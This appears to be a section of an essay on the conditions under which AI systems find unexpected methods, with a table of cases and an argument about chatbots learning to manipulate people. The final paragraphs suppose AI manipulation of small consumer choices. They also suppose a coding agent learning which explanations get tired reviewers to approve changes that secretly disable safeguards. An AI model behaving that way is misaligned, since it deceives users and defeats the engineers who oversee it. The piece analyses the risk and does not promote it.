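
### Where new methods appear

Most of the AI systems that found unexpected methods could practise cheaply, and a computer scored every attempt.

| Case | Kind of surprise | Were trials cheap? | Was scoring automatic? | Were people the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Early arrival | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo's 37th move | Unexpected method | Yes | Yes | Only as opponents in a game |
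| Digital evolution | Unexpected method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Riding boxes in hide-and-seek | Unexpected method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attackers that beat KataGo | Unexpected method | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-3's learning from examples | Ability nobody was aiming at | No, training was expensive | Yes | No |
| Cicero | Early arrival, mainly in strategy | For moves, but not for talks with people | For results, but not for trust | Yes |
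| Nuclear chain reaction | Unexpected method | No | No | No |
| Replacing radiologists | Expected ability that came late | For reading scans, but not for the whole job | Partly | No |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks for a link between plentiful practice and new methods, because nearly all successful AI systems of the period learned from huge numbers of automatically scored attempts. It would look much the same if such practice did nothing to make a system more inventive.

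Comparisons within a single project are more convincing. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience their hide-and-seek agents learned from at each step to a quarter of the usual amount, training failed before the agents learned to lock the ramps. In Diplomacy, self-play stopped producing good strategies once success depended on people the program had never practised with. Szilard's idea shows that a person can think of a new method from theory, without easily repeated trials, but such trials do seem to make new methods much more likely.

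Conversation with people meets these conditions only in part. A popular chatbot can get enough trials. If 700 million people each had one conversation with it a week, the total would pass 380 million, the number of rounds before the hide-and-seek agents rode boxes, in less than four days. Scoring the conversations is harder, because a company can automatically record their length, ratings and any purchases, but not whether a person now believes something false or would betray an employer if asked.

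An AI could get around this by practising on simulated people, whose reactions a computer can score. But the programs in Lehman and colleagues' collection often learned to exploit errors in a simulation. Some of Sims's swimming creatures moved at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, which caused errors in the program that calculated their motion. An AI that practised on simulated people could likewise learn tricks that fail on real ones, unless someone had matched the simulation closely to real behaviour, as Dezfouli and colleagues did for their simple tasks.

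If the pattern holds, the first unexpected manipulations should affect small choices that people make often and computers record, such as whether to click, buy or send another message. Persuading someone to make a single ruinous decision should come much later, unless the AI can adapt what it learned from the small choices.

Software companies may be an exception. Their engineers approve or reject many code changes every day, AI agents now write a large share of those changes, and computers record each decision. An agent whose training rewarded approval could learn, over a huge number of attempts, which explanations make a tired reviewer stop checking. An engineer who would refuse a request to disable a safeguard might still approve a long, well-explained change that also disabled it.
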